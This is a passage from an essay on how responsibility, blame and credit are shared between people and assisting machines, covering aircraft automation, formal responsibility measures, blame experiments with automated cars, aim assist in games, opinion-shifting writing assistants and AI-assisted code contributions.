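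Boeing's changes to MCAS follow the rule about ability and authority fairly closely. The new version compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column, as Boeing (2019) explained when the Indonesian report came out. Boeing also promised to revise its manuals and training. A pilot who knows about MCAS and can overcome it would have a much weaker excuse for letting it crash the aircraft.

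## Dividing the outcome between operator and machine

Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash without ranking them. Many readers would like something more exact, such as a percentage for Boeing and another for the crew. Several researchers have proposed formulas for calculating such percentages, and others have asked members of the public whom they blame. The formulas measure only causal responsibility. People who assign blame also consider what each party knew and ought to have done, so they can disagree with a formula without being wrong.

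### When either would have been enough

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* begins with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of her six supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way. If she wins 11–0, no single voter could have, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make that party's act decisive. Each winning voter gets 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election, where five other people would have to switch first. Anyone whose act was not a cause gets 0.

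Suppose a child runs into the road, and the driver and the car's emergency system brake at the same moment. If either alone would have stopped the car in time, the driver's braking becomes decisive only if the system's is taken away. That is one change, so k is 1 and her degree of responsibility is 1/2, as is the system's. If the car would have stopped a metre too late with only one of them braking, both were needed, so k is 0 for each and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

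These numbers add up to 2 in the second case, so they are not shares. In the collision with the motorcyclist, the daydreaming driver's drift, her car's swerve and the motorcyclist's decision to pass at that moment each get 1. Each of the nine Lion Air factors would also get 1 if the crash would not have happened without it, so the numbers would not help rank them. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of causation that considers what is normal, because normality affects what people call a cause. Under that definition, the motorcyclist, who was riding normally, might not be a cause. But someone would have to decide what counts as normal for a new machine.

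The answer also depends on how much detail the model contains. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. A model that records only who threw gives each child 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit gives Billy 0, while Suzy gets 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the modeller allows that Billy's accurate throw might have missed. The same can happen with a car's data recorder. If it shows only that the driver and the machine both steered left, each gets 1/2, but if it also shows that the machine completed the swerve before the driver began to turn the wheel, the driver gets 0.

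Chockler and Halpern move from causal responsibility to blame by adding what the person believed beforehand. Her *degree of blame* is her expected degree of responsibility across the situations she thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

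Chockler and Halpern's measures of responsibility and blame work well for silent corrections. When a geneticist pastes a gene name into Excel and it becomes a date, the error depends on both her paste and Excel's rule, so her degree of responsibility is 1. Her degree of blame is 0.05 if she thought there was a 5% chance of a conversion, and 0 if the possibility never occurred to her. Chockler and Halpern point out that a lawyer might argue for using what a person should have believed rather than what she did believe. By that standard, a geneticist in 2021 would have a degree of blame near 1. Their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives the person had, so even the degree of blame falls well short of moral responsibility.

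### Why α is not a share of the outcome

The arbitration weight α measures the machine's share of a blended command, but not its share of the outcome. If the operator and the machine both push straight towards the cup, either could have brought the robot's hand there alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, whatever α is. If the machine's pull moves the hand the last centimetre into a candle, both were needed, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, even if α was only 0.1.

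Dividing the outcome into shares fails in a more basic way when the two contributions interact. Suppose a surgeon should move her hand one centimetre and the robot should scale the movement down by a factor of ten, so that the instrument moves one millimetre. She moves two centimetres by mistake, and a fault makes the robot scale the movement down by a factor of only five. The instrument moves four millimetres, three more than it should.

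The surgeon's error alone would have added one millimetre, and so would the robot's. Together they added three, because scaling multiplies the hand's movement. If an investigator starts from the correct movement and introduces the surgeon's error first, her error accounts for one millimetre and the robot's for two. If he introduces the robot's error first, the figures are reversed. The surgeon is therefore responsible for one-third or two-thirds of the excess, depending on the order of the calculation. The Shapley value, a standard solution in game theory, averages over the possible orders and here gives each party half. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing about the instrument makes it the correct one.

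With shared autonomy, it is hard even to identify the machine's separate contribution. Amazon's picking system headed for a particular item because the operator was looking at it and pushing towards it. Using α as the machine's share of the pick would ignore that the machine's information came from the operator.

### Counting the options that remain

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, take a different approach, designed for road users and others who share a space. They ask how many safe moves one party leaves another. If a car has n₀ safe moves when its neighbour does what is expected, and n when the neighbour does what it actually did, the neighbour's causal responsibility for the car's situation is:

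(n₀ − n) / n₀

A neighbour that leaves the car no safe move scores 1. A negative score means the neighbour gave the car more room than usual, which George and colleagues call being courteous.

In one simulation, two agents on a narrow lane each move one step towards the other and collide. The expected behaviour is to stay still. The first agent's move reduces the second's safe moves from six to five, for a score of 0.17. The second agent's move reduces the first's from four to three, for a score of 0.25. The scores differ because the first agent had less room to begin with. They also depend heavily on the expected behaviour. If both agents were expected to move one step to the right, the first would score 0 for doing so, while the second would score 0.4 for the same collision. This seems right for a road where traffic has to keep moving, but it means somebody must settle the rules of the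 road before applying the formula.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) replaces the grid with continuous movement, and *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups. Both still deal with separate agents that limit each other's movements, whereas an operator and a correcting machine produce one movement together.

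The idea can be extended to that case by treating the machine as the party that restricts the operator. Suppose α stays at 0.65 in the cup-and-glass example, and the operator's command is as strong as the machine's. Whichever way she pushes, the hand can't move more than about 33 degrees to either side of the cup. She has lost about 295 of 360 degrees, a reduction of 0.82. This figure describes her situation better than α does, because an investigator can use it to see what she could still have done. However, it treats all directions alike, so a virtual fixture that blocked the same number of directions would get the same score even if every blocked direction led into an artery.

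### The operator's share over many decisions

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure something else again, which is how much of the operator's behaviour the machine leaves unexplained. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's responsibility as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

In the fraction H(Z|Y)/H(Z), Z is the action carried out, and Y is everything on the machine's side: what it measured, what it concluded and what it chose or recommended. H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. The denominator is how uncertain the action is to someone who knows only how often each action occurs. The numerator is how uncertain it remains once that person also knows Y. The remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The result is 0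 if the machine's variables fully determine the action and 1 if they give no information about it.

Suppose a machine inspects parts and recommends rejecting half of them. An inspector makes the final decision and overrules the machine one time in ten, equally often in each direction. Half the parts are still rejected, so the entropy of the decision, H(Z), is one bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can guess the decision with 90% accuracy, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The inspector's responsibility is therefore 47%.

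That is surprisingly high for someone who nearly always agrees with the machine. If she overruled it one time in a hundred, her responsibility would be 8%. If she ignored it altogether, her responsibility would be 100%. If she always did the opposite of what the machine recommended, her responsibility would be 0%, because the recommendation would predict her decision perfectly. So the ratio measures how independent her decisions are of the machine, which is not always what people mean by her contribution.

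The calculation requires averages over a long run of decisions and assumes that the human and the machine behave in a stable way, which an operator who is learning or getting tired does not. When Douer and Meyer apply the model to an autonomous weapon that identifies targets, they make the stronger assumption that the operator knows how accurate the weapon is and combines its advice with her own observations in the best possible way. The general formula doesn't require this assumption, but predictions about a system nobody has used yet do.

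On these assumptions, the operator's responsibility falls below 20% once the weapon is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, and is close to 0 once it is more than three times as good. This holds even though she makes the final decision on every target. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human to approve each action can be an empty safeguard. Her share of the responsibility rises if her preferences differ greatly from the designer's, for example if she is much more worried about hitting civilians, because she should then rely on the weapon less.

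The ratio suits machines that advise, but it can give badly wrong results for machines that correct. A surgical robot's instrument moves exactly as the tremor filter's output directs, so knowing that output leaves no uncertainty about the movement. The ratio therefore puts the surgeon's responsibility at 0, even though every movement began in her hand. A modeller could avoid this by excluding any information the machine got from the operator. But if the machine infers its goal from the operator's joystick input, as in shared autonomy, it isn't clear what information would be left.

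### Testing the predictions

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model with sixty students who acted as quality inspectors. A rectangle appeared on a screen, and long rectangles were more likely to be defective. A coloured square showed the machine's classification. For half the students, the long and short rectangles overlapped so much in length that they were hard to tell apart. Every student worked with an accurate machine and a less accurate one, for 100 trials each, and the researchers analysed only the last fifty of each. They calculated each student's actual responsibility from these decisions. Afterwards the students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

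| Student | Machine | Predicted | Measured | Own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were close in two rows and rather low in the last, but far off for less accurate students with an accurate machine. These students should almost always have followed the machine, but they trusted themselves too much and did worse than the machine would have done alone. Their causal share consisted mostly of bad decisions to overrule good advice, so a larger share is not an achievement in itself.

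In a second experiment, thirty less accurate students worked with two accurate machines, one of which raised far more false alarms because its designer was supposedly much more worried about missing a defect. The model predicted that students would take on more responsibility with this machine, and they did. They took on 85% with it and 43% with the other, compared with predictions of 73% and 12%, so the earlier error appeared again.

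The students judged their own contribution quite well. Across the six conditions of the two experiments, their average ratings correlated at 0.94 with measured responsibility. This shows that they ranked the conditions correctly, but not that they knew the percentages, because the ratings were on a different scale. The ratings also depended more on how good the students thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. And the students could see the machine's opinion on every trial, whereas an operator whose input is silently corrected cannot.

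### A single decision

An accident investigator usually has one event to explain and no long run of similar ones. For this situation, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two measures in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*: the human's share of the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the decision was.

In their example, 20% of items are signals, which the operator should accept. The machine classifies an item as a signal, and on that evidence alone the probability that it is one would be 72%. The operator's own observation strongly suggests otherwise, and on its own would put the probability at 1%. Someone who combined the two correctly would arrive at 8%. The first measure compares distances between these estimates:

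D(combined, machine alone) / [D(combined, machine alone) + D(combined, human alone)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. The combined estimate is much closer to the operator's than to the machine's, and her share of the information is 79%.

She rejects the item, which turns out to be a signal. To judge how reasonable her choice was, Douer and Meyer compare its expected payoff with that of the best available choice. Rejecting was worth 7.6 points on average and accepting was worth −8.4, so she made the best choice and gets the maximum score of 1. She did nothing wrong, even though she supplied most of the information behind a decision that turned out badly. An investigator who looked only at the 79% might easily blame her.

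The first measure describes how a perfectly rational operator would have weighed the evidence, but the real operator may have weighed it differently. The second depends on the units of the payoffs, because it uses the ratio of their exponentials. A choice worth 7.0 points when the best is worth 7.6 scores 0.55, but if the analyst counts in tenths of a point, as 70 and 76, the same choice scores 0.002.

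Douer and Meyer set the human's share at zero when the machine alone dictated the action, as in automatic emergency braking, and apply their formulas when the human's choice dictated it. The daydreaming driver would get zero for her car's swerve, which seems right. But this leaves a larger gap for silent corrections, because neither case covers a blended action or a landing in which the software reduced the pilot's pull.

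### What people say instead

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, compared a formula with people's opinions at an Israeli cheese factory. When one of the factory's thirty milk tanks is empty, a sensor alerts the control room, and an operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full tank as empty. The factory has roughly 144 alerts a day, so about one in 3,900 is false.

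Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator believes that a tank is full, the alert is right in 99.8% of cases. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels in ruined milk, compared with about 748 shekels in lost production for climbing the tank to check. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, and an operator who does so has a responsibility of zero under the ResQu formula.

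Douer and colleagues then described a case to five members of staff. An operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, while the supervisor who had filled the tank half an hour earlier was out of the room. The control-room operator thought the operator in the case had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker held him highly or fully responsible. The researchers compare this to a familiar error in which people explain others' behaviour by character and overlook circumstances.

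Five people are too few to establish a pattern, and the supervisor had a point when he said that the operator could have called him, which would have taken almost no effort. The calculation compared only flushing and climbing, so the operator's zero depends on leaving out this third option. But an operator who phoned a colleague about each of 144 alerts would get little else done, and nothing had marked this alert as unusual.

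Larger experiments have used car crashes. Awad and Levine (2020) described imaginary cases in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The main driver steers, and the second monitors and can intervene. Each can be a human or a machine. In a *missed intervention*, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve, so both make a mistake. In a *bad intervention*, the main driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into the pedestrian. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the two ratings were similar enough for the researchers to combine them. For machine drivers, the researchers asked about either the car or the company that made it.

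When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more in all five studies:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3, a choice between hitting one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The gap ran in the same direction across the studies but varied in size, and it was smallest in the study with the most participants. In the first two studies, the machine also received less blame when it shared the car with a human. As the main driver in a missed intervention, it received 68 points of blame when the second driver was also a machine and 57 when the second driver was human. A fully automated car received 76.

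In bad interventions, the human or machine that swerved got most of the blame. A mistake added 64 points of blame in the first study and 58 in the second, and the increase did not reliably differ between humans and machines. This matters for silent corrections because a machine that overrides a correct human and kills someone has clearly substituted its own action for the human's. Participants blamed the machine in that case, though the driver who had made no mistake still got about 20 points.

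However, the researchers told participants what each driver had done. After a real accident, witnesses may see only that the car swerved, and even the driver may not know whether she or the machine turned the wheel. A more direct test would describe the same swerve to everyone and vary whether the machine had changed the driver's input and whether she knew it could do so.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, studied the case of a driver who has very little chance to act. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and kept the 238 who passed attention checks. Each read one of five stories. In all of them, a car has been driving itself for a long time when it meets a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. She fails to, and the car crashes. In one story she has been watching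 the road throughout. In the others she has been distracted for a shorter or longer time, either on purpose, such as by looking for a podcast, or because her mind has wandered.

Participants held the driver far more responsible than anyone else, rating her about 65 points above the vehicle and about 56 above the manufacturer on a scale of 0 to 100. They understood that distraction made her less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they did not blame her less for that reason or shift any blame to the manufacturer. They rated distracted drivers about ten points more responsible than the attentive one, and it made no significant difference whether the drivers had chosen the distraction.

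In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) compared cars driven by a machine with cars driven by a person. They found that people blamed the automated vehicles more for mistakes, however difficult the situation was. Machines seem to be blamed heavily when they drive alone, and blamed less when a human in the car could have prevented the crash.

### A bias or a real duty

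Awad and Levine's results look most like a bias when the machine behaves identically in two stories but gets less blame in one because its partner is human. An earlier version of the work, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), reports that participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so the difference doesn't come from low expectations of machines.

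Part of this may have a more innocent explanation. When both drivers are machines, the same company presumably built both, so it has failed twice rather than once. Participants who were rating the company therefore had good reason to blame it more than when one driver was human. This would explain why the machine gets less blame when the other driver is human, but not why the human then gets more blame than the machine for an equally serious mistake.

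That second difference could reflect a duty. Most participants who explained their ratings to Beckers and colleagues mentioned what the driver was supposed to do. She had chosen to use the car, its manual told her to supervise it, and she should have expected it to fail at some point. People apply similar reasoning even to passengers with no controls. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible partly because they expected those occupants to foresee harm.

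A duty to supervise could also explain why the driver's ability made no difference to her blame. The attentive driver was in a better position to take over, so her failure to do so looks worse. The distracted driver could do less in the final seconds, but she should not have been distracted. If participants blamed one for the failure and the other for the distraction, their ratings would be similar even if they took ability into account.

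This defence works for the driver who went looking for a podcast. It is much weaker for the one whose mind wandered, because nobody can watch a machine that rarely fails for hours without losing attention. Beckers and colleagues point out that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods. They had not told participants about this research, and more than half of the participants had never driven a partly automated car. Most likely, participants were holding the driver to a real duty but overestimating how well anyone can perform it. If so, they might blame the driver less once they knew how hard supervision is, and it would be useful to test this in an experiment. If they still blamed the driver as much, the case for a bias would be much stronger, and so would the worry about moral crumple zones.

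The argument from duty hardly applies to an operator whose machine has a function that its maker never disclosed to her, as happened to the Lion Air crews with MCAS. People who blame such an operator as they would a negligent supervisor hold her to a duty she did not have.

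## Credit for assisted play, writing and code

If Excel turns a gene name into a date and a geneticist publishes her list without checking it, her colleagues can reasonably blame her. If the spreadsheet instead silently corrects a gene name she mistyped, the list is accurate, but she deserves no praise for catching the mistake. She didn't know about or cause either change, but a person can be blamed for failing to act, while credit usually requires having done something.

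### Why credit and blame come apart

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, apply this difference to people who use AI to produce text or pictures. John Danaher, one of the co-authors, quotes the core of the argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can deserve blame for a bad result that she caused through recklessness or negligence, even if she did not intend it.
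2. She deserves credit for a good result only if she put in effort, showed talent or contributed something comparable.
3. Generative AI lets her produce the result with less effort and talent.
4. It does not reduce her duty to take care over what she releases.
5. So using it lowers her credit for good results but leaves her blame for bad ones where it was.

Step 4 is the weakest. It holds for someone who knows that her chatbot invents references and submits its text unread, but it fails when the maker never disclosed the machine's contribution, as with MCAS. The asymmetry therefore applies mainly to help the operator knows about, since secret help can reduce both blame and credit.

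People's judgements only partly fit the asymmetry. In an experiment published in 2024, participants in the UK, the US, China and Singapore judged people who had used language models. They generally gave more credit for a good text when the model was personalised to the user, but personalisation mostly made no difference to blame for a harmful text. British participants, however, blamed the user more for a harmful text if she had used any model at all, so their standard for blame did not stay the same.

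Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, worry about how losing credit affects working life. Achievement is part of what makes work meaningful, and a good result is a worker's achievement only if it comes from their own effort and ability. If a machine takes over the difficult part, the worker has achieved less, even though the result may be as good as before or better. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap, which mirrors the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

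Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that the thesis is ambiguous between a weak claim, that automation can open achievement gaps, and a strong claim, that automation leaves people with fewer possibilities for achievement on balance. The weak claim is easy to accept but does not establish the strong one, because a machine that removes one difficulty may allow people to take on another. A surgeon whose robot steadies her hand loses the achievement of holding it still, but she may achieve a harder operation by sewing vessels that she could not otherwise have sewn.

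That reply works best where people can choose harder tasks, and less well in a competitive game, where the task is to beat another player and helping one side changes what the win means.

### Helping the weaker player

Researchers have used aim assistance to even out matches between players of different ability. *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play* (Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues, 2011) compared three techniques in a shooting-gallery game. Slowing the cursor over a target did not significantly narrow the gap in scores. Pulling the cursor towards targets did, and so did an area cursor, which counts a shot as a hit if any part of a region around the cursor touches the target. Weaker players had more fun when the help made them competitive. Even after learning about the help, they thought it a good way to balance a group game.

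A shooting gallery mainly tests aim. In *Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games*, Vicencio-Moreira (2016) tested aim assistance in a realistic three-dimensional game in which two players hunted each other. Ten novices each played an expert in five-minute rounds. The trailing player got more assistance with each kill she fell behind, up to ten levels. The area cursor improved the novices' accuracy, but neither it nor bullet magnetism significantly narrowed the score gap. Novices got lost on the map, and experts healed themselves with health packs between fights. By the time the assistance became strong, many novices were too far behind to catch up.

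Vicencio-Moreira then made the help much stronger and tested it on fifteen new pairs drawn from novices, intermediates and experts. For a player four kills behind, one of the two range settings for bullet magnetism rose from 48 units to 132. A prolonged version kept some help running for 30 seconds after the scores drew level. A combined version also showed each player where the opponent was and changed the damage from each hit. At the highest level of help, the weaker player could survive 50 shots and needed only two body shots to kill the opponent.

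| | No help | Area cursor | Bullet magnetism | Prolonged magnetism | Combined help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the weaker player won, of 15 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average changes of lead per match | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Weaker players who called the match fair, of 15 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Stronger players who called the match fair, of 15 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

Every version except the area cursor reduced the difference in scores, though the reduction was significant only when novices played experts. The stronger player still won most matches. Players on both sides enjoyed the closest matches most, including the stronger players who suspected their opponents were getting help.

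Players found the help hard to notice, even though they all knew beforehand that some rounds might include balancing. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the amount of help they had received between about 2 and 4 on average. The combined version, which put an icon over the opponent, was unsurprisingly the most noticeable.

Weaker players also felt more competent with bullet magnetism or the combined help than with no help. Vicencio-Moreira infers that they credited their better results to their own ability. That is plausible, and it would fit the earlier finding that students felt more in control of a dot when a program quietly ignored their mistakes. But the questionnaire measured only how competent players felt, and they may have enjoyed hitting things without forming any view about the cause. The novices in the first match experiment, at least, did not mistake the help for superiority,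 since only two of the ten thought they were the stronger player with bullet magnetism, compared with four without help.

Visible help can take away a player's pride in her results. Vicencio-Moreira cites earlier work in which assisted players felt that the system deserved all the credit and that their achievements meant nothing. Hidden help avoids this disappointment because the player has a false belief about what she did. She may still deserve credit for moving well, choosing when to fight and firing at roughly the right place, but she cannot tell how much.

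Aim assistance apparently did not stop players from learning in an experiment by Gutwin and colleagues, which Kostic and colleagues describe. Players practised a shooting game with or without the assistance. The assisted group performed better and felt more competent while it was on. Once the researchers removed it, the two groups showed no significant difference in how much they had improved. The assisted players could take credit for the skill they developed, even if some of their earlier hits depended on the software.

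Telling everyone about the assistance may do less harm than designers fear. *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?* (Sako, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025) describes one-on-one matches between four players with upper-limb disabilities and five able-bodied players. The average score difference was 556 without aim assistance and 282 to 344 with it. Disabled players won at most one match in each condition without assistance and three to five in each condition with it. Disclosing the assistance made no notable difference to the results or to how fair the players thought the matches were.

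Nine players are too few to rule out an effect of disclosure, but seven of them wanted the game to disclose assistance. The disabled players saw no need to hide theirs. Less experienced able-bodied players wanted to know because it would help them accept losing, while the skilled ones expected to win anyway. Golf has long disclosed assistance through handicaps, which let a weak player beat a strong one. Since both players know the handicap's size, nobody takes the result as proof that the winner is the better golfer.

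### Assistance and cheating

The research games helped whichever player was losing, but commercial shooters mostly help gamepad users, and mouse players complain when matched against them. A petition, *Add input-based matchmaking to Apex Legends PC lobbies*, calls for gunfights to depend on "raw player skill rather than software-assisted tracking". Respawn, the studio behind *Apex Legends*, reportedly considers the current strength of aim assist fair. GameRiv's *Apex Legends Devs Say Current Controller Aim Assist Is Fair* says that weakening it too far would make the game worse for a large part of the audience.

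"Raw skill" is a less obvious standard than the petition suggests. Without aim assist, the result of a match between a gamepad player and a mouse player depends partly on their devices. The University of Saskatchewan's *Aim assist in the crosshairs* distinguishes fair competition, in which individual skill is the only real difference between players, from balanced competition, which gives weaker players a better chance. Aim assist for gamepads could in principle make competition fair by cancelling the difference between devices, but if it overcompensates, it gives gamepad players credit for the software's accuracy.

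Studios have been adjusting that compensation. For *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, released in November 2025, Treyarch changed rotational aim assist, which turns the player's view to follow a moving enemy, so that it starts only when the player is already moving the aiming stick in the target's direction, according to PC Gamer. Windows Central reports that aim assist also became considerably weaker overall and slightly stronger at long range. The stick requirement matters more for authorship than the change in strength, because a player no longer gets credit for following an enemy she isn't trying to follow, and the executed action depends more closely on what she is attempting.

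On 17 August 2026 Electronic Arts, the publisher of *Apex Legends*, disclosed in *Anti-Cheat and Aim Assist Update* (EA_Mako, 2026) that it had altered the game on 10 July to stop players manipulating aim assist. Accuracy on controllers had since fallen by about 2–4%, partly because the exploits no longer worked. The company had kept the change quiet to avoid helping cheats. That is a good reason for a short silence, but for five weeks honest players could have missed shots that the game would previously have helped them make, and blamed themselves. A post on the company's forum, *Controller aim assist feels much weaker after the update*, shows how such a change can feel to a player. The writer found aiming "slipperier" after an unnamed update and asked whether anyone could confirm that something had changed.

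Studios and players have to decide which help counts as cheating. Kicevski (2026) reports in *PUBG Broadens Console Anti-Cheat to Target Lag Switches and Single-Fire Tools* that the shooter *PUBG* has widened its console enforcement to cover tools that fire faster than any person could. In November 2026, *Apex Legends* extended its detection of unauthorised controller hardware to every mode and platform, according to Kicevski's (2026) *Apex Legends Has Deployed Enhanced Controller Cheat Detection on Every Platform*.

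Aim assist is part of a contest whose terms the studio sets, while a player who uses a cheating tool secretly gives herself an advantage outside those terms. Her opponents agreed to play against gamepads with aim assist, at least if they knew about it, but not against her tool. The mechanism can't be the difference, since a cheat program that bends a shot by two degrees does the same thing as bullet magnetism. The amount of help can't be the difference either, since a weak cheat program may improve a player's aim less than the game's own software does.

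Whether a player is cheating depends on her conduct, while credit depends on what produced the result. If the game secretly helps a novice, she is not cheating, because she did not choose the help, but her win is still weak evidence of skill. Someone who uses a banned tool for one shot in a hundred is cheating, even though most of her hits are entirely her own.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

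Aim assist can move a shot but seldom changes whom the player wants to shoot, whereas writing suggestions can change what the writer wants to say. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by asking 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad.

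Independent judges then classified the opinions in the posts. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The opinions people gave in a later survey had also shifted towards the assistant's side. Most participants thought its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

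Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) extended the finding to other public questions, such as the death penalty, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice its bias or its influence. Warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not remove the effect. Similar arguments shown to some participants as ordinary text had less influence than the suggestions did, so something about writing with the suggestions, beyond reading new arguments, added to their effect.

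An assistant that changes a writer's opinions is a problem for the combined test of correction and substitution, which depends on whether the operator would have accepted the change given her aims at that moment. Suppose a writer is mildly against social media. The assistant offers a sentence in its favour, she accepts it, and two sentences later she believes it. Each suggestion fits her aims when she accepts it, because the previous one has changed them. Every suggestion therefore passes the test, even though the finished post argues for something she did not want to say when she started.

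The post may still be hers. People often change their minds while writing, and a friend who talks someone out of an opinion doesn't become the author of her new one. If she weighed the suggested argument and found it good, the opinion is hers in the same way as one she got from a book, but she has less claim to have reached it herself if she accepted the suggestion because pressing a key was easier than typing. Williams-Ceci's comparison with ordinary text suggests that such easy acceptance is at least part of what happens.

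A writer who accepts an assistant's suggestion and publishes it in a post is answerable for the post, because she saw the words and could have deleted them. Accepting the suggestion makes the statement hers, but it does not earn her full credit for the thought behind it. If the assistant was deliberately slanted and changed her mind, its maker also bears some responsibility for that change, particularly if the maker did not tell her about the slant.

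In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Draxler, Werner and colleagues had people write postcards with a language model, in two studies with 30 and 96 participants. Participants mostly did not feel that they owned the text the model had generated, yet they tended not to name the AI as an author. Personalising the text to the participant's style made no difference to this. Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

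The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect, but it also occurs with human ghostwriters. Participants who believed that a person had written the text for them also signed it, and the gap between who they thought owned it and whom they named as author was larger than with AI. People normally sign a postcard to show who is sending the greeting, not who drafted it. But a student who signed a ghostwritten essay would be taking credit for someone else's work, because the signature on an essay certifies who wrote it.

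Suggestions can also change how a text is written without changing its message. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festivals. When a model offered suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. Someone describing Diwali may approve every word and still leave out details she would have included on her own, and those details would not appear in a record of the suggestions she accepted.

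### Who signs the code

Software projects keep unusually good records of who contributed what. Git, the system most of them use, stores each change as a commit with an author, a date and a message. The message can end in labels called trailers, such as "Co-authored-by", which names an additional contributor. Some AI coding tools automatically add one that lists the tool as a co-author.

A different trailer, "Signed-off-by", is meant to ensure that a known person takes responsibility for every line. The Linux kernel project introduced it in 2004, after a company claimed that Linux contained its code. By signing off, a contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin. She certifies that she wrote the contribution in whole or in part and has the right to submit it under the project's licence, or that it came from someone else on terms that allow her to pass it on. The certificate does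 not cover how hard she worked.

The Linux kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants, added to its documentation around the start of 2026, separates responsibility for code from credit for the tool's help. An AI tool must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the code's origin. The human who submits the code must review everything the tool generated, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" label gives the tool's name and version.

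The Linux kernel's rules on tool-generated content don't require contributors to disclose small, mostly corrective help, such as spelling corrections, completion of a variable's name, automatic reformatting or mechanical renaming. A generated function is different because the tool has made choices that the programmer might not have made, and a reviewer may want to look for different mistakes.

This arrangement puts the credit-blame asymmetry into practice. The labels divide credit between the programmer and the tool, but the sign-off makes the programmer alone answerable for the code. She is answerable even for twenty lines that a model wrote, which may seem harsh, because only she can explain the code, repair it when it breaks and decline to submit it. The model cannot make a promise about licensing, and its maker has never seen the patch. If she could excuse a bug by pointing to the "Assisted-by"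 line, checking the code would fall to the volunteers who review it.

The rule is fair because the programmer can read every line before she signs, but it becomes less fair as the volume grows. Someone who submits ten thousand generated lines has formally accepted all of them but cannot have considered each one. The sensible response is to submit only as much as she can read, since nobody forces her to sign for more.

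In 2025 QEMU, which makes software for simulating computers, decided to decline contributions containing AI-generated code, even when a person signs for them. The same certificate has a contributor confirm that she has the right to submit her code, and QEMU's developers reasoned that she could not do so confidently while the legal status of a model's output was unsettled. They accepted that she could answer for the quality of generated code, but doubted that she could know where it came from.

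### Copyright and the human author

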